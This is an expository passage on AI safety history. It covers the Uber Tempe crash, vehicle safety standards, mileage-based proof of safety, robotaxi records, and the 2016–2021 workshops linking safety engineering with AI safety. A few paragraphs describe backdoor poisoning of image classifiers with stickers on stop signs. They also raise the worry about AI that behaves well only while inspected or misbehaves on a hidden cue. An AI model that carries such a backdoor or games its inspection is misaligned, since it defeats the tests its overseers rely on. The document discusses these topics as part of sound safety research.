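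ISO/IEC TR 5469 also omits mass catastrophe, although its definition of harm has no upper limit. The committee gives no reason, but its stated purpose was to help developers use AI in safety functions, which usually protect the people near one machine. Besides ALARP, the report's benchmarks for acceptable risk include a French principle, *globalement au moins aussi bon*, under which a new system must be at least as good overall as a comparable existing one, and minimum endogenous mortality, which compares the added risk of death with the natural death rate of the age group least likely to die. Both were designed for dangers that kill a few people at a time and give no limit for an event that could kill everyone.

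## Self-driving cars: the Tempe crash and proof of safety by mileage

A self-driving car has to cope with whoever is on the road, whereas a neural network that stops a warehouse truck works in one building, among people the owner can train. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across the street. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber's self-driving division, the Advanced Technologies Group, had added its own sensors and driving software. The software was in control, and an Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the crash, largely from the car's own recordings.

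### What the software took her for

The road was dry and had street lights, and the car was travelling at about 44 mph in a 45 mph zone. Its radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The software classified each object as a vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its previous positions and a goal typical of its class, such as continuing along its lane for a vehicle.

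| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane, or nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
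| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The car recorded no fault in any sensor or system, and the predictions failed because of the design. Whenever an object changed class, the program discarded its previous positions, so it repeatedly treated Herzberg as a new object that seemed to be standing still. The program also assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only if they were near a crosswalk, and she was not. It might still have predicted her path from her movement if it had consistently recognised her as a pedestrian, but it never recognised her as one.

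People at Uber knew about jaywalkers, but its self-driving program did not allow for them. Uber trained its test drivers with motorised dummies that moved into the road, and the drivers told the NTSB that they routinely met real jaywalkers. Similarly, the Mars lander's engineers had known that its legs could give a false signal. After the crash, Uber changed the program to keep an object's history and to allow for jaywalking. In a simulation, the new version began to brake more than four seconds before the point of impact and avoided the crash. This result is encouraging, but Uber ran the simulation itself, using a crash it already knew about when it changed the program.

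### The second without braking

The program detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to wait one second before responding whenever a collision called for very hard braking, because engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The pause gave the program time to check the hazard or the driver time to take over, but the driver got no warning when it began. After the pause, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gently, even if hard braking would have made the impact less severe.

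How much did the pause matter? When it began, the car was about 22 metres away and doing 43 mph, or 19.3 metres per second. Uber's limit on braking was 7 metres per second squared, so braking at that rate at once would have given an impact speed of

√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22.3) ≈ 7.8 metres per second

which is about 17 mph instead of the actual 39. But Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up, and under that limit the car would still have hit her at roughly 35 mph. The pause was a bad design, but the four seconds of wrong predictions before it did more harm.

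The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which could recognise pedestrians and cyclists. Uber's system switched it off because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk and found that its system would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing body, drove a standard car at a dummy with a bicycle and got broadly similar results. The NTSB notes that Uber's system was in some respects worse at avoiding collisions than the Volvo system it replaced.

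### The driver and the company

The plan for an emergency depended on the woman in the driver's seat, whose phone was streaming a television programme. She looked down towards it for 34% of the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road as the crash. She looked down 6 seconds before the crash, looked up about a second before the impact, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking in time.

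The test driver had completed the route 73 times with the software driving and had recently received a performance award. The NTSB cites decades of research on what it calls automation complacency, the tendency of people to watch a machine less carefully the less often it fails. A company that relies on a test driver whose car handles 73 trips without trouble must plan for this complacency.

Uber had made the driver's job harder. Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried one person to watch the road and another to record events. Uber then put more cars on the road by giving both tasks to the driver, with a tablet to simplify the recording. Other developers, such as Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, used two people per car, according to Fortune (2019). Uber's cars had cameras pointing at the driver, but supervisors seldom looked at the recordings. Between April 2017 and February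 2018, they caught 18 drivers breaking the rule on phones. They dismissed nine and retrained nine, but still checked only occasionally.

The division employed over 1,000 people, but it had no safety department, no formal safety plan and nobody whose only job was safety. Its head of operations was responsible for safety on top of other duties and had no experience in safety management.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to watch the road. It listed as contributing causes Uber's poor risk assessment, its poor supervision of drivers and its lack of measures against complacency, "all a consequence of its inadequate safety culture". It also listed Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, with a high level of methamphetamine in her blood. Putting the driver first follows the older habit of looking for the last person who could have prevented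 an accident. An engineer who uses Leveson's system safety methods would probably reverse the order, since Uber could have corrected all of its failings before the crash.

### Four standards and one crash

The car industry defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, which is close to Guide 51's freedom from intolerable risk. Its main standard is ISO 26262, which applies functional safety to road vehicles. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), by Carnegie Mellon engineer Philip Koopman and Miami law professor William Widen, reviews the standard's definitions. Under ISO 26262, a hazard comes from malfunctioning behaviour, meaning a failure or something the designers did not intend. Designers grade each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the situation arises and whether the driver could control it. The last criterion makes little sense for a car without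 a driver.

At Tempe the program paused before braking and discarded the positions of reclassified objects by design, so there was little for ISO 26262 to catch. According to ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe. ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality" when that assumption is false. Harm can come from an incomplete specification, such as one that doesn't provide for jaywalkers, or from inadequate performance, such as a sensor system that cannot classify an object consistently. These shortcomings do no harm until some condition triggers them, such as a person wheeling a bicycle across the road at night. The standard also covers predictable misuse, such as a driver who stops paying attention.

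| Standard | Question for the developer | What it would have caught at Tempe |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Could a fault in the electronics or software hurt someone? | Very little |
| ISO 21448 | Could the car hurt someone while working as designed? | No provision for jaywalkers, unstable classification, an inattentive driver |
| UL 4600 | Is there a sound argument, with evidence, that the whole vehicle is acceptably safe? | Nobody had shown that one driver would stay alert |
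| ISO/PAS 8800 | Do the learned components have the properties that such an argument needs? | Unstable classification, if a learned component caused it |

The last column is hypothetical. Only ISO 26262 existed at the time of the crash, and the three ISO documents are for production vehicles, not prototypes. ISO 21448 was still being developed, and a provisional version, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), came out ten months after Herzberg's death. In EE Times' *AV Safety Ventures Beyond ISO 26262*, Riccardo Mariani, then in charge of functional safety technology at Intel, pointed to the Uber crash as a reason ISO 26262 was not enough. The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 extended the standard to every level of driving automation and added a chapter on monitoring cars after their release.

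Koopman helped to draft UL 4600, an American standard for self-driving vehicles that requires a safety case. ISO 26262 leads developers to reduce each hazard separately, but UL 4600 strongly recommends adding up the risks of the whole vehicle, and it counts damage to property, animals and the environment as well as injuries. Because it accepts that developers will release cars with some hazards still undiscovered, it requires them to track indicators of safety in use and feed the results back into the design. One weakness, which Koopman and Widen acknowledge, is that whoever writes the safety case also decides what "safe" means in it.

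ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, applies to production vehicles whose safety-related systems use AI. It focuses on machine learning and serves roughly the same purpose for cars as TR 5469 does for industrial machines. It describes properties that support a claim of no unreasonable risk, but ISO notes that it leaves out the details of particular methods, including deep neural networks. ISO classed it as due for revision in February 2026, little more than a year after publication.

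None of the four specifies how safe a self-driving car has to be. ISO 21448 gives an example of a pass mark, one accident per given number of kilometres, which the developer would take from traffic statistics. That sounds easy to check by driving.

### How many miles without a death

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the American research institute RAND, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated how far a developer would have to drive its self-driving cars to demonstrate their safety. According to RAND, Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and crashes killed 32,719 people in 2013, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

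Suppose a self-driving car kills people at exactly this rate, r = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. The chance that it drives n miles without a death is

(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

For 95% confidence that the car is better than this, a car that was only as good must have no more than a 5% chance of passing by luck. Setting e^(−rn) to 0.05 gives

n = ln 20 ÷ r = 2.996 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take about 12.5 years. According to Paddock, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles as of 2016. The other rows of the table come from the same formula and a little more arithmetic.

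| What the developer wants to show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| Fewer reported injuries than human drivers (77 per 100 million miles), after a test with no injuries | 3.9 million |
| Fewer deaths than human drivers, after a test with no deaths | 275 million |
| Fewer deaths than human drivers, after a test with one death | 435 million |
| Fewer deaths, for a car that is really 20% better | 6.2 billion |

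The last row is so large because the developer has to tell a small improvement from chance. If human drivers would cause E deaths over the distance, luck moves the count by about √E. A 20% improvement can be told from chance only when 0.2E is larger than 1.645√E, so E must be at least 68 deaths. Even then, a car that was 20% safer would fail the test half the time. Kalra and Paddock estimate that the required distance ranges from hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles, depending on the question, and conclude that test-driving is not a practical way to prove safety.

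The calculation also favors the developer by assuming that every test mile is like the miles customers will drive and that the car stays the same throughout. Strictly speaking, a developer who rewrites the software after 200 million miles must start counting again from zero. Uber's cars had driven the route in Tempe about 50,000 times. If each trip was a full lap of 11.2 miles, they covered 560,000 miles, too few to draw any conclusions about deaths. In 2018 the NTSB told the government that road testing by manufacturers "cannot serve to demonstrate safety", and asked for a definition of system safety before testing on public roads begins.

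Mileage can't provide useful evidence about a catastrophe that happens once. To be 95% confident that the yearly risk of human extinction from AI was below 1 in 10,000, someone would need ln 20 ÷ 0.0001, or about 30,000 years without an extinction. The AI systems would have to stay the same throughout, but developers replace them within months. Zero is also the only count anybody could ever record, because nobody would survive an extinction to record it. A developer can learn from a count of zero road deaths because deaths could have occurred and the developer would still have been there to count them.

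### Robotaxis: Waymo's numbers and Cruise's accident

Injuries are common enough to count, and Waymo, Google's sister company, has used them to measure its cars' safety. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023) studied 7.14 million miles that its taxis drove with no one at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, up to October 2023. They reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, or about three crashes in total, so one more would have raised the rate by a third.

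The figures have grown since. In March 2026 Waymo compared its injury crashes with the number it would expect from human drivers:

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 262 | 10 |
| One vehicle hits the back of another | 102 | 57 |
| Pedestrian | 66 | 5 |
| Cyclist | 46 | 7 |
| Motorcyclist | 31 | 6 |
| Other types | 138 | 26 |
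| Total | 645 | 111 |

That is 83% fewer, and 90% fewer without the rear-end collisions. The gap is far too large to be luck, but its size is less certain. Waymo's own staff did the 2023 study, and Waymo publishes the comparison. Outsiders can check part of it, because companies have to report crashes to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The "expected" column is harder to check, because it depends on which human driving counts as comparable to a taxi that works in particular districts of a few cities. The table also counts injuries and does not directly measure deaths.

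Cruise had also promoted its safety by comparison with human drivers. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise taxi, which braked hard but struck her. The taxi stopped, lost track of her, and then pulled over to the side of the road, dragging her underneath. Pulling over is a standard way for a self-driving car to reach a safe state, but because the taxi had lost track of the pedestrian, the manoeuvre added to her injuries. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. The company later admitted giving federal investigators a false report of the accident, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxis in December 2024.

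Koopman and Widen use this accident and others to argue that a lower average risk is not enough. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 cases of robotaxis getting in its way, often because a car had stopped when its software couldn't handle the situation. Robotaxis also drove into wet concrete and through the tape around emergency scenes. Many of these incidents injured nobody, and a count of crashes would leave them out.

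Koopman and Widen also ask about a system that halves all road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. If 100 people die each year, 10 of them pedestrians, the new figures would be 50 and 20. Pedestrians would have good reason to object despite the lower total. Koopman and Widen would therefore define safety as meeting a set of constraints, only one of which limits total risk. Others would cover traffic law, risks to particular groups, and interference with emergency services. This definition is persuasive for cars, but somebody still has to decide whose constraints count. Guide 51 leaves that decision to society's values through its use of the word "tolerable".

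Lawmakers have begun to define how safe is safe enough, though in words rather than numbers. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write principles under which self-driving vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The UN's regulation on automated lane keeping, in force since 2021, uses a similar comparison to decide which collisions the system must avoid. This is a harder test than Kalra and Paddock's, because their average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles includes deaths caused by drunk and reckless drivers. If careful drivers cause half as many deaths per mile, proof by mileage would take 550 million miles instead of 275 million.

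In the US, at the time of the Tempe crash, the NHTSA only invited developers to submit safety assessments and didn't evaluate them. By late 2019, 16 developers had submitted one, while 62 had permits to test in California alone. The NTSB recommended that the NHTSA require the assessments and review them. In 2021 the NHTSA instead began requiring crash reports, which come only after the harm has happened.

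### The trolley problem and overpopulation on Mars

While engineers worried about sensors and test drivers, the public heard about a different danger, that a self-driving car might have to choose whom to kill. Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in 1967 as a philosophical puzzle about whether to steer a runaway tram away from five people and towards one. Self-driving cars seemed to make this puzzle practical. The Moral Machine, a website that MIT researchers opened in 2016, showed visitors a car with failed brakes and asked whether it should kill passengers or pedestrians, the young or the old, people or pets. It collected about 40 million answers from around the world.

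The study was remarkable as research on moral opinion but misleading as a guide to safety, because its puzzle assumes that the car can identify exactly who is in front of it and predict what each manoeuvre will do. Uber's software variously classified Herzberg as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and it had no choice of victims to make. Earlier braking would have saved her, and that would have been right under any moral theory. Koopman and Widen mention that a German government commission proposed in 2017 that cars should not use people's personal characteristics to choose between victims.

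Like MIRI's value specification problem, the puzzle concerned what a machine should prefer. But MIRI feared a machine that would skillfully pursue a badly written goal, which is very different from a car whose brakes have failed.

Another image came from Andrew Ng, a leading machine learning researcher who was then chief scientist at Baidu, a Chinese web company that was developing self-driving cars itself. In a 2015 interview, Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*, he said that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Both might be serious problems in hundreds of years, but in his view nobody could work on them productively yet. He repeated the comparison at a conference the next year, where, Fortune (2016) reported, he expected robots to take people's jobs long before they were clever enough to be a danger.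 People who worried about extinction noticed, and a forum post, *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, passed the remark on. (UFAI is short for "unfriendly AI".)

Ng claimed that dangerous AI was very far off and that early work on it would be useless. His estimate of hundreds or perhaps thousands of years now looks too long. Early work can also be useful even if the danger is distant. *Corrigibility*, which Soares and colleagues published the same year, stated one part of the problem precisely enough for others to work on. But Ng had a fair point about attention. Three years later, a self-driving car killed somebody through faults that engineers already knew how to look for, and the company responsible had no safety department.

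### Are cars a good model for AI?

Many of the safety practices used for self-driving cars could be copied for advanced AI. Developers can widen the conditions of use in stages. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it used a one-mile loop and drove no faster than 25 mph, with two people in each car and a camera that sounded an alert if the driver looked away. Regulators can demand accident reports, order recalls and withdraw permits, as California did with Cruise. An independent body with no power to punish can investigate accidents and publish its findings for competitors to learn from. Hardly any of this requires a theory of intelligence. The Tempe investigation also shows how much a regulator can learn about an organisation, since asking for Uber's safety plan would have revealed most of its failings before the crash.

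RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* argues against waiting too long, because cars in widespread use would travel more miles, learn faster and become safer sooner. If human drivers kill over 30,000 Americans a year, a delay also leads to deaths. The argument depends on how much harm an early mistake does. A crash kills a few people, the developer corrects the fault, and every later trip in every car is safer. Someone who expects great benefits from AI in medicine can make the same argument, but only about mistakes of that size. If a single mistake might be impossible to recover from, releasing a system early to learn from its failures is no longer a way to make it safer.

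One failure can stop many self-driving cars at once, because a whole fleet runs the same software and may depend on the same network. In August 2023 a line of Cruise taxis stopped in San Francisco. Koopman and Widen say this was attributed to a concert that had overloaded the mobile phone system, and they ask what would happen after an earthquake. This is the same common cause problem as with the cooling pump and its backup, but on the scale of a city. It is also the part of the cars' record most relevant to AI models, since millions of people may use copies of one model at once, and every copy has the same faults.

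Experience with self-driving cars is less helpful for dealing with a system that might behave well only while somebody is inspecting it. The NTSB could reconstruct the last 5.6 seconds before the Tempe crash because Uber's software recorded what it had computed, including its mistakes, and had no goal that a false record would have served. People wrote Cruise's false report, and investigators know how to deal with people who leave things out.

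## The joint workshops of safety engineers and AI researchers, 2017–2021

Judging whether a self-driving car's learned software is safe takes knowledge of both safety engineering and machine learning, and few people had both in the mid-2010s. From 2016 a small group of organisers tried to bring the two professions together at workshops, along with people worried about human extinction, so that the groups could share methods and agree on what their words meant.

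### Pittsburgh, June 2016

On 28 June 2016, Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) held a public workshop on safety and control for AI. *Workshop on Safety and Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Carnegie Mellon University, 2016) expresses the hope that people who build AI, people who apply it and people who work on assurance (the grounds for confidence that a system is safe) will collaborate. Its example of a hard case is an autonomous vehicle driving through roadworks on a rainy night.

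*Workshop Explores How Artificial Intelligence Can Be Engineered for Safety and Control* (Spice, 2016) announced a workshop with 17 technical experts. The programme in Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* (2016) lists four panels. The last was on systems and safety engineering and included Drew Bagnell of Uber, less than two years before Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg. The speakers at a smaller technical meeting the day before included Dario Amodei, whose *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had come out that month, and Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with extreme risks from technology. Petras (2016) also sent the invitation to safety engineers through their mailing list, in *Invitation to attend White House / CMU Safe AI workshop*.

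One attendee, who worried about extinction, later published notes on the two days and warned that they gave superintelligence more attention than the speakers had. According to the notes, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft amused the audience by calling superintelligence the elephant in the room, and said scientists would have to engage with the experts who were concerned. Amodei regarded the long-term dangers as extreme versions of accidents. He thought it was too early to work on them directly and recommended starting with current systems. Mallah argued that even a slight mismatch between a machine's values and human ones could do great harm, but nobody asked him about it in the panel afterwards.

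Several speakers wanted safe AI partly because accidents would frighten the public. Andrew Moore, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, warned that one accident could freeze research while hundreds of saved lives went unnoticed. Andrew Grotto of the National Security Council compared AI to genetically modified crops, which Europeans had largely rejected, and Britain's research council had feared a similar backlash when it sponsored principles of robotics. For someone with this worry, talk of machines ending humanity is part of the problem because it could itself provoke a backlash, whereas Mallah would still be worried even if AI never caused an accident.

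The official outcome was friendlier than the mood among attendees. In October, OSTP recommended investing in research on AI's longer-term capabilities and how to manage the challenges they bring. MIRI called the result "very promising" in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016).

### Vehicles, and only vehicles

In 2017 Mario Gleirscher, Stefan Kugele and Jonathan Sprinkle started a workshop on the safe control of autonomous vehicles, known as SCAV. Gleirscher, Kugele and Linker (2018), in *SCAV’18*, summarise the second meeting, in Porto, for which they accepted six of eight papers. They describe four ways to make a vehicle safe:

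- Prove that the controller never leaves a set of safe states, which is also the idea behind barrier functions.
- Build the controller to avoid faults or keep working despite them.
- Follow a published standard.
- Write an argument, with evidence, that this particular vehicle is acceptably safe.

Gleirscher and colleagues want engineers to combine the approaches, since a proof alone can't settle what "acceptably safe" should mean. They also criticise standards that assume a person will take over when the electronics shut down, because a car without a driver has to keep working after a fault.

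All of this concerned safety in the engineers' sense. Several months later Gleirscher, by then a visiting researcher at York, sent the safety engineers' mailing list a call for papers (*CfP*, 2018) for a workshop whose wider scope included artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that could do any intellectual task a person can.

### Three series

Huáscar Espinoza, who worked at CEA, the French atomic energy commission, co-organised three new series of workshops. Each met alongside a larger conference, which largely determined who came.

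| Series | Host conference | First meeting | Where the organisers worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAISE | SAFECOMP, on safety-critical computing | Västerås, Sweden, 18 September 2018 | CEA, Atos, York, Bath |
| SafeAI | AAAI, on AI in general | Honolulu, 27 January 2019 | CEA, Cambridge, Liverpool, Valencia, Lockheed Martin |
| AISafety | IJCAI, on AI in general | Macao, 11–12 August 2019 | CEA, Nanyang, Liverpool, Thales, Hong Kong, Valencia, Cambridge, Future of Life Institute |

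The Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering (WAISE) had the most striking steering committee. Its call for papers listed Stuart Russell, who had helped devise the off-switch game, Roman Yampolskiy, who had proposed AI safety engineering in 2011, and Philip Koopman, who later helped write a standard for self-driving cars. The other three members were Raja Chatila, Nozha Boujemaa and Mark Nitzberg of Russell's centre at Berkeley. Members of a steering committee mostly lend their names, so the list is better evidence of goodwill than of joint work. But the call also reached engineers directly, because Faria, a member of the programme committee, posted it to the same mailing list (Faria 2018, *WAISE 2018*).

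The call's 29 topics include all five problems from *Concrete Problems* and the alignment of values and goals, along with certification, runtime monitoring and the safety of human–machine interaction. But the organisers described the purpose as ensuring that individuals and their property come to no harm, which is close to the definition in ISO/IEC Guide 51. They therefore welcomed papers on value alignment as contributions to safety around cars and care robots.

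Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which studies threats of human extinction and the collapse of civilisation, joined next. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge and Mauricio Castillo-Effen of Lockheed Martin, the arms and aerospace company, were among the editors of the *Proceedings of the AAAI Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019* (Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh et al., 2019). CSER took part to embed safety in the wider field of AI and to give safety researchers somewhere to publish, according to its *SafeAI Workshop* (2019). It also sponsored the Macao meeting, according to its *AISafety workshop at IJCAI 2019*. Mallah joined the organisers there, so the *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019*, edited by Espinoza, Yu and colleagues, lists the Future of Life Institute beside Thales, a defence and aerospace company. SafeAI's *Organizing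 Committee* adds John McDermid, a safety engineer at York, for the 2020 meeting.

The organisers knew the mix of fields was awkward. In their opening slides, *The AAAI-20 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2020) told participants that anyone could probably criticise any paper harshly, since most authors would have missed some important issue from another field. They asked for constructive discussion and said the community must be "voraciously interdisciplinary" to be useful.

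### What people presented in 2019

According to *Reports of the Workshops Held at the 2019 AAAI Conference* (Barash, Castillo-Effen and colleagues, 2019), the first SafeAI workshop received 33 submissions and accepted 12 as full papers and another ten as short papers for a poster session. The report gives the acceptance rate for full papers as 39%, although 12 out of 33 is 36%. Because about two-thirds of the submissions were accepted, the workshop's subjects mostly reflect what people chose to send.

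The table sorts the papers from the first SafeAI and AISafety workshops by subject, based on their titles and sessions. The lists of papers come from dblp, a computer science bibliography (*SafeAI@AAAI 2019*, 2019; *AISafety@IJCAI 2019*, 2019). Each total includes one invited paper, and a few papers could go in a different row.

| Subject | SafeAI | AISafety |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles, robots and planning | 6 | 4 |
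| Attacks on learned systems, and privacy | 5 | 2 |
| Requirements, testing, explanation, ethics and bias | 4 | 5 |
| Value alignment, human control and general AI | 6 | 8 |
| Other learning methods | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 22 | 21 |

None of the 43 titles mentions extinction or catastrophe. Four papers (9%) have AGI in the title or session name. Counting everything in the fourth row gives 14 papers, or about a third, but some of those concern the ethics of present-day systems. The share that bears on catastrophic risk is somewhere between 9% and a third.

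Papers could often be read as being about either ordinary engineering safety or AI catastrophe. Peter Eckersley's invited paper at SafeAI had the subtitle "why your AGI should not have a utility function", but it starts from proofs by philosophers that no single ranking of outcomes for a population can satisfy all of our strong moral intuitions. That is as much a problem for a program that rations hospital beds as for a superintelligence. Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison addressed the off switch by proposing to move an interrupted robot into a virtual world, so that it would not learn to avoid interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong had changed the learning method for the same purpose.

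A team from IBM won the best paper award for a way to detect backdoors. An attacker might slip altered pictures into the training data, such as stop signs with a small sticker, labelled as speed limit signs. The trained network reads ordinary signs correctly and passes its tests, but misreads any stop sign with the sticker. IBM's method groups the training pictures by the network's internal responses to them. A stop sign with a sticker produces different activity from a genuine speed limit sign, even though the network gives both the same label, so the altered pictures can be found. This is ordinary security, since the attacker is a person, but people who fear deceptive AI also worry about a system that passes every test and misbehaves on a particular cue.

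In Macao, the invited paper came from York, where McDermid, Yan Jia and Ibrahim Habli were working on a framework for assuring autonomous systems. Two of the four papers in the programme's reinforcement learning session proposed ways to limit side effects. In one, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind penalise an agent for cutting itself off from states it could have reached by doing nothing. Smashing a vase incurs the penalty because no later action can restore the vase. This is the kind of general penalty *Concrete Problems* had called for.

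That May, Krakovna had also helped to run Safe ML, a workshop at the machine learning conference ICLR that explicitly aimed to unite near-term and long-term safety researchers. Only 5 of its 35 accepted papers (14%) concerned long-term safety or value alignment, and 14 were about adversarial examples, inputs made to fool a network (Krakovna 2019, *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report*). So the low share of long-term safety papers at SafeAI and AISafety was not limited to meetings that safety engineers helped to organise.

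Panellists at Safe ML cautioned that near-term and long-term problems are often similar but that the solutions may not transfer. One of the five long-term papers, by Ryan Carey, can illustrate this. It tested quantilisers, which pick at random from the better-scoring actions instead of taking the best one. If one plan in a million scores highest only because of a flaw in the objective, an ordinary optimiser always picks it, but a quantiliser that picks from the top 10% does so only once in 100,000 choices. Carey found that quantilisers avoided this problem in modified versions of simple simulated tasks, including a pinball game. That error rate is excellent for a game, but it may be far too high if a single bad choice would be impossible to recover from.

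### Who defines "safe"?

Eckersley worked for the Partnership on AI, an association of technology companies, charities and universities. The charter of its safety working group, *Safety-Critical AI*, treats safety as an urgent short-term question, in areas such as medicine and transport, and as a pressing longer-term one. The longer-term part concerns systems that must fit the ethics and needs of the people they affect, and doesn't mention extinction.

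The best question in the charter is who defines what it means for a technology to be safe. Guide 51 leaves that to society. The Partnership asked how users and regulators should influence AI developers' choice of safety constraints, and whether training or certification could help. It listed best practices, datasets and test environments among the possible results. These are sensible aims, but members could adopt them without agreeing on who defines safety.

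York took a narrower approach. Its Assuring Autonomy International Programme, which McDermid led and the charity Lloyd's Register Foundation funded, was compiling a "body of knowledge", a reference work on how to show that robots and other autonomous systems are safe. York's engineers began with the systems that regulators would soon have to approve, so they did not have to address the larger questions.

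### The AI Safety Landscape

The organisers of AISafety tried to answer the question of terminology directly. They gave part of the Macao meeting to a project called the AI Safety Landscape, and the call for papers invited short position papers for it. Speakers pitched each "dimension" of the subject, and panels discussed it.

In slides on the project, Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, in *AI Safety Landscape*, argue that AI safety is stretching the limits of traditional safety engineering, and that aligning the two requires more consensus on terminology and meaning. They wanted a map of generally accepted knowledge that would apply to most problems in the field and might grow into a formal body of knowledge. They had three existing maps to draw on:

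- The Future of Life Institute had a landscape of research topics in AI safety.
- York had its body of knowledge.
- DeepMind had a division into specification (giving a system the right purpose), robustness (making it withstand disturbances) and assurance (monitoring and controlling it).

The project held its second workshop on 6 February 2020 at Bloomberg's offices in New York, the day before SafeAI. One item for discussion was "Should we add AGI to the landscape?" The argument in favour, according to the slides, was that several AGI safety problems, such as value alignment and explainability, have counterparts in present systems, which links the subjects in important ways. The argument against was that AGI was still hypothetical and some of its safety problems would not appear in practice until more powerful systems existed, so they might matter less to safety engineers and regulators in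 the near term.

Espinoza and colleagues record no decision. The argument against makes sense for a handbook whose readers have to approve a vehicle next year, but it is weak as a principle of safety engineering, because hazard analysis exists to list harms before they happen. A better objection is that in 2020 nobody could describe an AGI well enough to analyze its hazards.

The participants couldn't settle the rest of the map either. They debated whether to build on an existing set of categories or start from scratch, and whether ethics needed its own category. They also noticed that policy and governance were missing. They agreed that the result should be an interactive tool with different entry points for researchers, engineers and regulators, but not on whether it should be a wiki. One suggestion was to concentrate on mapping terms from one field to another. That would have been the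 most useful part for anyone dealing with both meanings of "safety", since each field could keep its own.

Individuals from more than a dozen organisations promised to contribute. The organisers planned to publish a specification within a couple of months and to meet next at IJCAI in Japan that summer, but the pandemic delayed the conference until January 2021 and moved it online. The project then became a Consortium on the Landscape of AI Safety. Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2021) invited participants to join it in *The AAAI-21 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety*. A directory of standards bodies still listed the consortium as active in October 2021. The entry, *Consortium on the Landscape of AI Safety (CLAIS)* (2021), describes a planned online knowledge base whose first subject is terminology.

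The consortium's vocabulary did not take hold. In 2025 Habli, who had co-written the invited paper in Macao, was still documenting with Fearnley how far the use of "AI safety" had drifted from the engineers' definition.

### A survey by system instead of by danger

Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2019) offer a different way to connect the fields in their SafeAI paper, *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics*. They observe that AI safety papers usually combine one danger, such as resistance to interruption, with one kind of system, such as a reinforcement learner, so few people outside that specialty can use the results. They therefore list characteristics that any AI system might have and that could affect its safety. Some are internal to the system, some concern how its surroundings affect it, and some concern how it affects its surroundings. A second, broader list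 includes how people supervise a system, how it can be modified and what motivates it.

A designer could use such a list to ask whether a warehouse truck keeps learning after delivery, whether it can change anything besides its own position, and who can correct it. The same questions apply to a far more capable system, much as in the "PRA for AI" framework that followed in 2025. The survey describes the list as a first step. It identifies where to look for a danger but doesn't estimate how large the danger is.

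Hernández-Orallo and Martínez-Plumed, who worked on AI in Valencia, wrote the clearest joint paper in the two 2019 volumes with Shahar Avin and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studied existential risk in Cambridge. Neither volume seems to contain a paper that a safety engineer from industry or York wrote with somebody from an organisation concerned with human extinction.

### What lasted

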